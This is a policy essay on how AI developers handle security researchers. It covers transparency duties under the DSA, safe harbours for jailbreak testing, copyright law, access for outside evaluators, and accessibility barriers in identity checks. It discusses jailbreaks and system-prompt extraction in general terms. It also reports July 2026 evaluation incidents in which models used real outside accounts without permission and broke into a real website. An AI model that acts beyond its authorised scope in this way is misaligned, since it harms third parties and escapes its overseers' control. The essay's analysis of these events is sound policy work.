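All hosting services must give the user a statement, but only online platforms, which share users' content with the public, must also send it to a public database run by the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone can consult the database or analyse it by computer. Researchers can, for example, count how many accounts a platform suspended by automated means.

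It's unclear how far Article 17 applies to AI services. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had classified a chatbot this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess the service's risks every year and give approved researchers data for studying them.

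It is still unclear whether the Article 17 duty applies to ChatGPT, because the duty falls on hosting services and a search engine isn't necessarily one. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", so the duty could apply to some of its features and not others.

The threshold for such a designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and in late 2025 Anthropic reported a number well below that. The general duties on hosting services don't depend on this threshold. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but its overview doesn't list them. The report also says that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.

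OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers more of its services: ChatGPT, its search feature, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. The data include account restrictions and users' complaints. But OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access.

Even if Article 17 applied to every part of both services, it would cover only some of the four types of denial. It applies most clearly to a closed account, provided the user's prompts count as information the service hosts. A blocked request might qualify as a partial suspension of the service, but that would be a strained reading.

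Article 17 doesn't seem to cover a failed application, because the company is judging who the applicant is, not something they posted. It probably doesn't cover the August withdrawals either, since OpenAI attributed them to its own error. The members who most needed an explanation would therefore have had no right to one under the article.

### A model denial record

A developer could apply the useful parts of Article 17 to all four types of denial. In the hypothetical record below, Joana has applied for Daybreak Blue, and the identity check couldn't read her passport. The last column shows which totals the developer could publish from each field.

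| Field | Joana's record | Possible public total |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 November 2026 | Denials per quarter |
| Type of denial | Failed application | Denials of each type |
| Type of applicant | Individual without an employer | Denials of individuals and organisations |
| Programme and tier | Daybreak Blue | Denials in each tier |
| Task | Checking a flaw in open-source software | Denials for each kind of work |
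| Rule applied | Identity document unreadable | Denials under each rule |
| Decision made by | Automated check | Share of decisions made without a person |
| Reason sent | Yes, the same day | Share of people who got a reason |
| Appeal | 10 November, reviewed by a person | Appeals per 100 denials |
| Outcome | Approved on 13 November | Share reversed and typical waiting time |

Joana would receive every field. The public would see only the totals.

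Suppose a developer published its access figures for one quarter. The number of applications would have to come from somewhere other than its denial records, because those don't include people who were granted access.

| | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 500 |
| Refused | 600 (30%) | 100 (20%) |
| Appealed | 200 | 50 |
| Reversed | 80 | 10 |
| Share of appeals reversed | 40% | 20% |

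If the reviewers were right, at least 80 of the 600 refusals of individuals (13%) were mistakes. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone refused, the number would be 240 (40%). The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. For organisations, the same reasoning gives 10 to 20 mistakes among 100 refusals. In this example, the check works less well for individuals, which nobody could have learned from the refusal rates alone.

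The developer could use the rule field to see what to fix. If 60 of the 80 reversals involved unreadable documents, the developer could improve the photo step without admitting anyone who had failed for another reason. In August, rejected members could have used the same field to see whether they had missed a new requirement or run into a fault.

### Objections to giving reasons and keeping records

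The main objection to giving reasons is that attackers would learn from them. A thief who learned which line of a prompt had triggered a classifier could change that line and try again. Similarly, an applicant who learned which feature exposed a forged passport could correct it.

This is a good argument against revealing the exact signal, but a weaker one against naming the rule. Anthropic already publishes the categories that its classifiers block, so an attacker learns little from being told that a request was blocked as "exploit development". A forger also learns nothing useful from being told that a photograph was too blurred to read. OpenAI already tells members when their plan has lapsed or their security settings no longer qualify.

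Attackers could still learn something by elimination. If OpenAI explained every innocent failure and stayed silent about the rest, applicants who got no explanation could infer that it suspected fraud. OpenAI could reduce this problem by using one broad label, such as "account risk", for several kinds of suspicion. Some honest applicants would get that label too and learn little from it, so they would need a person to review their case.

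Records of blocked requests could also expose researchers' unpublished findings, such as the flaw in Joana's library. Anyone who stole the records would have a list of unpatched vulnerabilities, many with a partly written exploit. OpenAI acknowledges part of this risk when it tells users not to send exploit targets or confidential data to support unless it specifically asks for them through an approved channel.

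A denial record doesn't need to include the request itself. A description such as "checking a flaw in open-source software" is enough for the totals and doesn't identify the library. If Joana appeals, a reviewer will probably have to read the exchange, but the developer could keep it separately and delete it after the appeal. CVP members already have to let Anthropic retain their data by default, so a short record would add little to their risk. If the developer doesn't store a customer's data, the record might be the only trace of the decision.

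Very small totals can also hint at who a researcher is and what flaw they are studying. If a developer reported one denial in a quarter for work on medical scanners, people in that field might guess who the researcher was and start looking for the flaw. The developer could combine small categories or leave out any count below ten.

Human review would cost more than the records. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, and its appeals page warns of slow replies. But there must be far fewer applicants to the security programmes than banned users, and the applicants have already given the company a name and a description of their work. A developer that can't afford to review every appeal could start with those applicants' appeals.

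## Rules for researchers who test the AI systems themselves

Until now Joana has used AI models to test other people's software. Suppose she rewords a blocked request, the model answers, and she suspects that the same wording would bypass its safeguards on other subjects. To find out, she would have to try it on other requests that the developer forbids, and each attempt could break the terms of use she accepted.

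### How terms of use deter testing

Developers write terms of use to stop people from misusing their models, but the terms also cover people looking for flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were among those that prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards. A developer could respond to a breach by closing the researcher's account or suing.

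Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who break technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022 the Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also defines that research as work on security flaws, so it may not help someone who tests whether a model writes racist abuse.

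Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation.

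Most testers probably never face a ban or a lawsuit, but the threat can still deter them. Suppose a researcher, Joana, thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer will close her account, which would cost her €8,000 in lost bug bounties. Her expected loss is €400 (0.05 × €8,000). If nobody will pay her for the jailbreak, she is better off not pursuing it. If every researcher in her position makes the same choice, the developer will suspend none of them, and its records will show no sign of a problem.

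Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who wait for someone else to go first, choose milder tests than they would like, or share their results only with close contacts. The accounts come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Everyone in these conversations had chosen to do such research, so the accounts leave out people who gave up on the idea and can't show how much testing the terms prevent.

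Researchers who test an open-weight model on their own machines don't risk losing an account, which is one reason so many early studies used Meta's Llama models. But a flaw in Llama may not exist in ChatGPT or Claude, and researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people use.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours.

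A *legal safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to sue researchers for testing its systems. The developer waives the terms that forbid testing, treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and makes no claim under Section 1201. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer makes it known that the research was done in good faith.

Under a *technical safe harbour*, a developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account. The developer offers an appeal and restores any account it suspended over good-faith research. It also promises not to limit research just because the results might hurt the company.

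In return, Joana would have to report the jailbreak promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid other people's data. If she sold the jailbreak to criminals, she would lose the protection. The legal promise depends on what she did, so the developer doesn't have to work out in advance whether she is honest. The promise wouldn't protect her from criminal prosecution, for example over illegal images that a model produced during a test.

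In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide, at their "final and sole discretion", whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, because a researcher can't rely on a promise that the company can reinterpret after an embarrassing result.

Under the proposed technical safe harbour, independent reviewers would do some of the vetting. One option is for a university or non-profit to approve researchers before they start. Researchers would access the model through the institution's keys, so the developer could trace any misuse back to the institution. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The other option is for researchers to register their plans with the developer. If the developer suspended a registered researcher, an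 impartial reviewer would hear the appeal, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

Joana might not benefit from either option. One of the proposed criteria for a developer to exempt a registered researcher is whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. A university could agree to vouch for outsiders, but it would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, which gives it a good reason to refuse people it doesn't know.

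### What developers have adopted

The table shows what Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Gave users some reason for a block | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its own discretion | No | No |
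| Cohere | Allowed adversarial attacks if testers reported harmful results | No | No |
| Google | None | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI came closest to a full legal safe harbour. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its existing protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. They had emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research but got no reply.

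Anthropic has since adopted parts of the technical safe harbour. Banned users can now appeal, although Anthropic's own staff decide the outcome. The company also authorises people to attack its safeguards, but only after accepting them into a bug bounty programme.

Safe harbours were still not standard in May 2026. That month, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper supported by Google, recommended that developers and evaluators include them in their contracts. That wouldn't help Joana, whose only contract is the terms of use.

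### The 2024 copyright decision

Researchers also tried to reduce the legal risk through the US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. In the 2024 round, academics and an industry group, the Hacking Policy Council, supported an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit output.

The Office recommended against it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three kinds of barrier that researchers said they had to get round:

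- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account is signing in with a valid password. Most of the district courts that have considered this held that it isn't circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who slows down is closer to obeying the limit than breaking it, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do so.
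- **Safeguards.** A jailbreak is a cleverly worded prompt, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the system processes it differently from any other prompt.

In each case the researcher may break the company's terms, but probably not Section 1201. The Office concluded that the obstacle to this research was the companies' control over their platforms. An exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's account. The Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own warning that legal safe harbours don't prevent account suspensions.

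The Copyright Office also wanted evidence that Section 1201 had deterred someone. One team of jailbreak researchers had left Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The Office accepted this as some evidence that account controls hamper research, but the team hadn't said that copyright law stopped it from bypassing them. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished the project, though Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees. Other teams had published jailbreak tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without any reported trouble.

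The Office found in the supporters' submissions no specific case of research dropped because of Section 1201. Such cases are hard to document, but the supporters could have asked colleagues to describe projects they had dropped. By contrast, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, accepted academics' general statements that the law had a chilling effect.

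NTIA and the Office also disagreed about using jailbreaks to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers often give a model and train it not to reveal. NTIA thought this would count as circumvention, while the Office thought it probably wouldn't. A court could side with either, so researchers who do this still run some legal risk.

The Office was also cautious because an exemption for some AI research might imply that all other testing was illegal. Suzy Wilson, a member of its staff, said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed that the subject deserved attention from Congress and regulators. In the final rule, published in the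 Federal Register (2024), the Librarian called the Section 1201 process "ill-suited" to such questions. The rule lasts three years, so supporters can try again in the 2027 round.

### What the EU promises outside evaluators

The EU's approach is to give testers access to AI models, rather than just protect them from punishment. The AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to assess those risks and test for dangerous capabilities. A code of practice sets out how they can do this, and developers who sign it commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel et al.). Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal workings and to versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers can't get.

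As RUSI's commentary points out, the code doesn't define "appropriate access." A developer could argue that a week with the public model is enough, while an evaluator looking for hidden dangerous abilities might need a month with the safeguards off. A general promise to admit evaluators also doesn't give any particular researcher the right to be one.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts could therefore, in principle, test a model without an invitation from its developer. RUSI reports that AI laboratories are reluctant to give the Office access because it also regulates them.

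### Who chooses the tester and who controls publication

| Route | Who chooses the tester | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The tester | The tester, who may lose the account |
| Researcher programme | The developer | Depends on the programme's terms |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Contracted evaluation | The developer | Depends on the contract |
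| UK AI Security Institute | The institute picks its staff, but the developer decides whether to share the model | The institute, presumably within its agreement with the developer |

A tester with an ordinary account has the most independence but the least access. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With *black-box* access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, and may let the tester retrain the model on new examples. *White-box* access covers everything, including the weights. Deeper access allows more rigorous tests but makes a leak more damaging, because anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

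Developers' programmes for researchers can offer free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get in. They also found that some programmes never told applicants they had been rejected. A company that chooses which researchers test its models may prefer friendly ones, but these impressions are weak evidence that OpenAI did so.

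Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and get free access to a model with Anthropic's latest safeguards. They must get the model to answer a set of dangerous biology questions. Joana's wording worked on a hacking request, so she would be eligible for a reward only if it also worked on those questions.

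She would also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. By contrast, coordinated disclosure of a software flaw normally ends with publication.

The stricter disclosure rule has some justification because a jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked might still work on another company's model, and the answers could help someone make a biological weapon. But other developers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's repair works. Anthropic could publish a short description of each jailbreak without its wording and let the tester confirm that the jailbreak no longer works.

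Contracted evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular often get much deeper access than the public, but the developer selects them and can decline to work with them again. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest. Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, though they may still depend on them for access.

### The UK AI Security Institute's access in September 2026

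Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute has tested models before release under voluntary arrangements with the leading laboratories. In September 2026, it became clear that its access also depended on the US government.

That month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to admit international partners. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test these models. The White House had asked both companies to hold back new models until US authorities had tested them.

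The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the rule applied "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic seemed to have complied, and OpenAI declined to comment.

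The US had a reason to go first, since a new model might find unpatched flaws in American networks. But the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch, and denying it early access removes a check while the developer can still fix any problems the institute finds. Once a model is public, the institute can presumably use it like any other customer, but customers can't switch off the safeguards.

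RUSI warned in June that the executive order on vetting new models put the US government ahead of every other partner and used a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. British testers can't look up that threshold, but they can read the published law that gives the EU's AI Office its powers.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give the institute early access without defying the White House, though the arrangement is still voluntary.

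### Outside tests that went beyond their limits

Developers also have reason to worry about what happens during outside tests. OpenAI (2026) describes two incidents in July in which models being tested for hacking ability reached real systems on the internet. The tests used special configurations with reduced safeguards, so the incidents don't show how the models behave for ordinary customers.

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute asked models to break into simulated networks. It gave them real internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without permission. The other 17 involved models from another laboratory.

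The institute had listed some systems as off limits but had not told the models how they were allowed to use the internet. It considers this omission a possible cause of the activity. Its security monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

Irregular ran the other test. It told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The fictional target's name also happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and informed the people affected. It found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account.

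Both incidents resulted from how the testers set up the tests. Stricter vetting wouldn't have prevented them, because both testers were specialists that OpenAI already trusted. So OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and what should make a tester stop.

### Whether a lone researcher could meet the conditions

Hurel and colleagues list security controls for outside testing, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They wrote before the July incidents and worried mainly about people, such as a thief who steals a tester's password or an evaluator who copies part of the model. Several of their controls, including isolated test environments, monitoring for unusual activity and a duty to report incidents quickly, would also help when the model itself does something it shouldn't.

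The table applies some of the controls to Joana. The second column is a judgement about a freelancer working from home.

| Control | Could Joana meet it alone? |
|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Yes, and Daybreak already requires one |
| Background vetting | Probably, if the developer accepts individuals |
| Secure storage of test records, and deletion afterwards | Yes, with some care |
| Prompt reporting of dangerous capabilities | Yes |
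| Access that expires automatically | Yes, because the developer sets it up |
| Security assessment before access begins | Difficult, if it's designed for organisations |
| Constant monitoring for unusual activity | No |
| Isolated environment for high-risk tests | Only if the developer provides it |

The last two matter most for tests like those in July. A model can act while Joana sleeps, and she has no colleague to watch it for her. Even the institute, which had security monitoring, took three days to notice that something was wrong.

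But Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for most of the technical controls, such as environments that testers can't copy data out of. If a developer hosted the test on its own computers, kept it off the internet and monitored it, Joana could supply the ideas without running a secure laboratory. The developer would then see everything she tried, so she would need a contract that let her publish the results.

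Hurel and colleagues also say that controls should be proportionate. They rate prompt-only access as one of the least risky kinds, though someone could still use a jailbreak to cause damage or copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Any paying customer already has this level of access. Joana can test whether her wording works on other subjects without a special environment or an unreleased model. She needs only a promise that she won't lose her account for trying it and reporting the result.

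## Accessibility research and disabled researchers

Disabled researchers face the same restrictions as other researchers and sometimes extra ones. A developer may withhold a capability that disabled people need. The checks for verified access may also be harder for disabled applicants to pass, for example if they require seeing a screen or plugging in a security key. Rules against automated browsing could also stop software that uses websites on a disabled person's behalf.

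Much of the evidence is about disabled people who use AI or prove their identity online, rather than researchers. It applies to a disabled researcher, such as a blind malware analyst, only to the extent that she has to do the same things.

### Facial analysis in Microsoft's Seeing AI

In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that guessed people's emotions, gender or age from photographs, and gave existing customers another year to use it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains that experts don't agree on what emotions are, and that the link between expression and emotion varies between regions and groups of people. Customers could also use the guesses to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

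Microsoft made an exception for accessibility, keeping the capabilities for apps such as Seeing AI, which describes surroundings to blind people. The product page, *Seeing AI*, still lists approximate age and emotion among the things the app recognises.

The exception helps blind users but does little for accessibility researchers outside Microsoft. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often Seeing AI misjudges the age of older women. Before the change, she could have sent thousands of test photographs to Microsoft's service. Now she presumably has to test the finished app by hand. She also can't build the same capability into her own app unless she gets it from another company.

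### Descriptions of faces in Be My Eyes

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In March 2023 it began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, an assistant that describes photographs from the user's phone. The assistant used GPT-4V, a model that could interpret images and that OpenAI hadn't yet released. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the number of blind and low-vision testers grew from nearly 200 to 16,000 by September.

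During the test, OpenAI began hiding faces from the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that the assistant still described the surroundings but no longer the people. OpenAI was worried that someone could use facial recognition to identify strangers from photographs.

Blind users were asking for AI to describe people, not identify them, a distinction Be My Eyes drew in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). Without descriptions, users couldn't check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, described clear anger among users, though he thought the reaction became "a bit irrational".

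OpenAI could separate describing faces from identifying people fairly well. In its own tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. The company said it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

Be My AI now describes people. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of how visually impaired people use it, found that it made mistakes about gender and age. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to assess her appearance. It raises the concern that models trained on conventional standards of beauty could affect how users feel about themselves. Accessibility researchers couldn't study either problem in the assistant until OpenAI stopped blurring faces.

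*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) discusses how Facebook's automatic picture captions also affect the people in the photographs. Blind testers often asked for facial recognition, which Facebook at first withheld over privacy concerns but later offered for people who opted in. The paper points out that even this choice can be uncomfortable, because someone who doesn't want software guessing her gender may feel pushed to let it name her instead.

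The Be My Eyes test is also a precedent for letting disabled people try a model before its release. The testers caught errors that a sighted person would have noticed but a blind user might have believed. In one case, the assistant confidently described a menu item that didn't exist. But OpenAI chose Be My Eyes as a partner, and a researcher with no connection to either company would have had to wait for the release.

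### Copied voices and retired models

In 2024 OpenAI gave only limited access to Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, which it had tried with people who had lost their speech. Someone who can no longer talk might want a computer to speak in their old voice, recreated from a recording, but a fraudster could copy a stranger's voice the same way. Microsoft also requires customers to register before using the professional version of Custom Neural Voice, its synthetic voice service.

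A wider release of voice-cloning models would help some disabled people and put others at risk. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed blind and low-vision Americans about proving their identity to government services. Several relied on the telephone because it was the most accessible method, and a cloned voice could get past a telephone check. One participant's neighbour had lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call that used an AI-generated voice.

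Limited access makes more sense for voices than for Joana's exploit. A hospital can check that the patient consents and that the recording is of them, but only Joana knows what she will do with an exploit. Limited access would still leave out people whose hospital has no agreement with the developer.

Developers can also withdraw a model that disabled people already rely on. In *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) surveyed people about GPT-4o's value as an accessibility aid and the harm of losing it. They disclose that they use the model as an aid themselves and belong to a campaign to keep it. Their survey is therefore better evidence that some people depended on GPT-4o than of how many did. Retiring a model also prevents accessibility researchers from repeating earlier tests on it.

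### Photographing an identity document

Suppose Rui, a blind malware analyst, and Inês, a bug hunter with limited use of her hands, apply for verified access as individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for a photo ID and may also ask for a selfie.

Rui has to find the right side of the card, fit all of it into the frame, and avoid glare that he can't see. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists blurry and cropped documents among the common reasons for failure. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* suggests trying again in better lighting, but that doesn't help Rui aim the camera.

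Participants in Oommen and Sharma's study had trouble photographing their IDs. One was locked out of her Social Security account because every photograph of her ID failed an automated quality check. She got no usable explanation and no other way to prove her identity. Another held the camera at elbow height to keep it steady, then ran the picture through text-recognition software to check that he had photographed the correct side.

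Oommen and Sharma report 16 interviewees in most places but 13 in one table, so their percentages aren't reliable. The individual accounts are detailed enough to show how the task goes wrong, but they concern government websites. Persona, the firm that checks identities for both AI developers, may handle the photographs better or worse.

A flatbed scanner would be easier for Rui because it holds the card flat and he wouldn't have to aim anything. But both developers reject scans and digital identity cards. They have some reason to reject scans, since a forger can edit one and send it without having held the card. Still, the rule removes two of the simplest ways for a blind person to avoid the camera.

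Inês can see whether the card is in the frame but may struggle to hold the phone still, so a stand might be enough for her. Either applicant could ask someone to help, but would lose some privacy. Several of Oommen and Sharma's participants had to share their Social Security numbers with helpers, and some had to say them aloud in a government office.

### Taking a live selfie

A live selfie is meant to show that the applicant is present and isn't holding up someone else's photograph. Rui may not know whether his face is in the frame. The FIDO Alliance's *Guidance for Making FIDO Deployments Accessible to Users with Disabilities* (2022) points out that some blind people can't keep their eyes open or look towards a camera. The alliance is the industry group behind the security-key standard that OpenAI uses.

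The number of attempts matters a lot. Suppose Rui has a 60% chance of taking a usable picture on each attempt, while a sighted applicant has a 95% chance. Both need one usable picture of the ID and one usable selfie.

| Attempts allowed for each picture | Rui passes both | Sighted applicant passes both |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 90% |
| Three | 88% | Over 99% |

With three attempts, Rui's chance of passing one picture is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and his chance of passing both is 0.94², or about 88%. The gap between the applicants shrinks from 54 percentage points to 12. These numbers are invented and assume each attempt is independent. If the software requires open eyes and Rui can't open his, he will fail every time.

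Anthropic promises several attempts at the check and a help form for people who use them all. OpenAI offers another attempt only in some cases.

### Using a hardware key

OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key could be easier for Rui to meet than the camera steps. The table gives some of the FIDO Alliance's ratings of how likely a person is to face a barrier.

| Action | Visual disability | Physical disability |
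|---|---|---|
| Scanning a face with a camera | More likely | Less likely |
| Plugging in a key | Less likely | More likely |
| Touching a key | Less likely | More likely |
| Holding a key against a phone | More likely | More likely |
| Finishing within a time limit | More likely | More likely |

These ratings are general guidance and don't come from timed tests with disabled people. *How Blind and Low-Vision Users Manage Their Passwords* (2025) also argues that hardware keys can suit blind people, who can feel the key and use it without assistive technology. *2FA* (2025), which covers disabled users more generally, argues that keys and biometrics make signing in much simpler than passwords do.

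One experiment had a much worse result. In *Usability Assessment of the OnlyKey Hardware Two-Factor Authentication Key*, Zeidieh and Sharevski (2023) asked ten blind or low-vision people to set up a key with six numbered buttons. The buttons didn't click, and the printed instructions didn't describe their layout.

To start, participants opened a text editor and held down button 3 for at least five seconds. The key then typed instructions into the document, and participants had 20 seconds to choose their own PIN. Some participants used screen-reader commands to hear the instructions while the key was still typing. This moved the cursor, so the text came out jumbled or went into other programs.

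Six of the ten participants ended up with a key whose PIN they didn't know, and had to reset it. Of the four who succeeded, three had usable vision, and the fourth got help from a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes. Zeidieh and Sharevski tested only this quick setup, not the desktop program that comes with the key. Many security keys have no keypad and need only a touch, so the result shows a problem with bad setup design more than with hardware keys in general.

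Rui also has to get through the web pages involved in using the key. In *Broken Access*, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2026) tested six screen readers with twelve ways of signing in, including a hardware key. They recorded each screen reader's speech, transcribed it with software, and compared the transcript with the words on the screen. The match was over 74% for ordinary text but below 50% in 22 of the 33 combinations of screen reader and sign-in method.

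The score measures how many words the two texts share. Suppose the screen reader says "insert your security key" and the program writes "insert your security quay". Three of the four words match, so the score is 3 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 75%, ignoring the extra weight the method gives to rarer words. A blind listener would understand the sentence, because "key" and "quay" sound the same. Akanda and colleagues used no blind participants for these measurements and describe their method as a first step before user testing. The low scores therefore suggest where to look for problems, but they don't measure how many blind people fail to sign in.

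They also found that screen readers don't make phishing links easy to recognise, so a blind user may type a one-time code into a fake site. This gives Rui a good reason to want a hardware key, since it gives him no code to type. But Akanda and colleagues found that keys are also vulnerable, for example to attacks that push the user towards a less secure method.

The physical key is probably the hardest step for Inês. She could buy a tiny one and leave it plugged in, but the FIDO Alliance warns that small keys are difficult to touch accurately. Signing in with a passkey on her phone, unlocked by her face, might be much easier, but OpenAI allows that only as her second sign-in method. If she can use the passkey from day to day, she may need help with the physical key only when she registers it. She may not need a physical key with Anthropic.

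Losing a key is another risk, and some people in the OnlyKey experiment worried about it. An OpenAI user who has lost every way of signing in needs a saved recovery key to regain access, and must then wait 48 hours. Without a recovery key, the user may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't bypass the security settings.

### Alternatives for people who can't pass

OpenAI appears to leave little room for adjustments. Its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company is "unable to provide any exceptions to this process", though it invites people with problems to get in touch. Support staff might help Rui find a button, but under that rule they can't accept a different kind of proof.

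Anthropic's help form is more promising because Anthropic staff offer to review failed cases. The guidance doesn't mention an alternative for disabled people, so Rui can't know before he applies whether staff could accept one.

Persona's *Accessibility Statement* describes manual audits by outside accessibility experts and a target of answering accessibility feedback within two to three business days. The company's technical guide, *Accessibility*, lists the screen readers it aims to support, including the widely used JAWS and NVDA. This should help Rui with forms and buttons. Neither page names an alternative to the selfie, which requires him to aim the camera even if the "Take photo" button is perfectly labelled.

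When Anthropic only needs to know a user's age, it already offers a choice of checks. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, users can take a selfie, photograph an ID, or share proof of age from an app. The choice matters because Yoti, which runs these checks, lists taking a selfie among the parts of its service that aren't fully accessible. Proving identity is harder than proving age, because the developer also has to connect the applicant with a particular document. Even so, a trained person could do this on a video call, telling Rui to move the card a little to the left. The call would cost more than an automated check, but only people who failed or couldn't use the automated check would need it.

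The FIDO Alliance similarly recommends that companies that hand out security hardware let people choose equipment they can use and provide another way to sign in if nothing suits them. OpenAI doesn't hand out the keys, but it decides which ones it accepts.

Cost and supply are separate problems from physical accessibility. Forrester warns in *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* that people with limited dexterity or vision may find hardware keys harder to use, and that keys may be unavailable in some countries. A discount helps a freelancer who can't afford a key, and wider shipping helps one who can't buy a key locally, but neither helps Inês if she can't press the key.

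### Assistive agents and human-verification puzzles

An AI agent can click and type on websites by itself, so a disabled person could use one to fill in a form that doesn't work with a screen reader. Many websites try to keep automated programs out with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

In 2023 OpenAI measured how well GPT-4V could solve CAPTCHAs. It warned that an easily available solver could help bots get past security measures and let AI systems use services meant for people. But a disabled person may want an AI agent to use such services for them.

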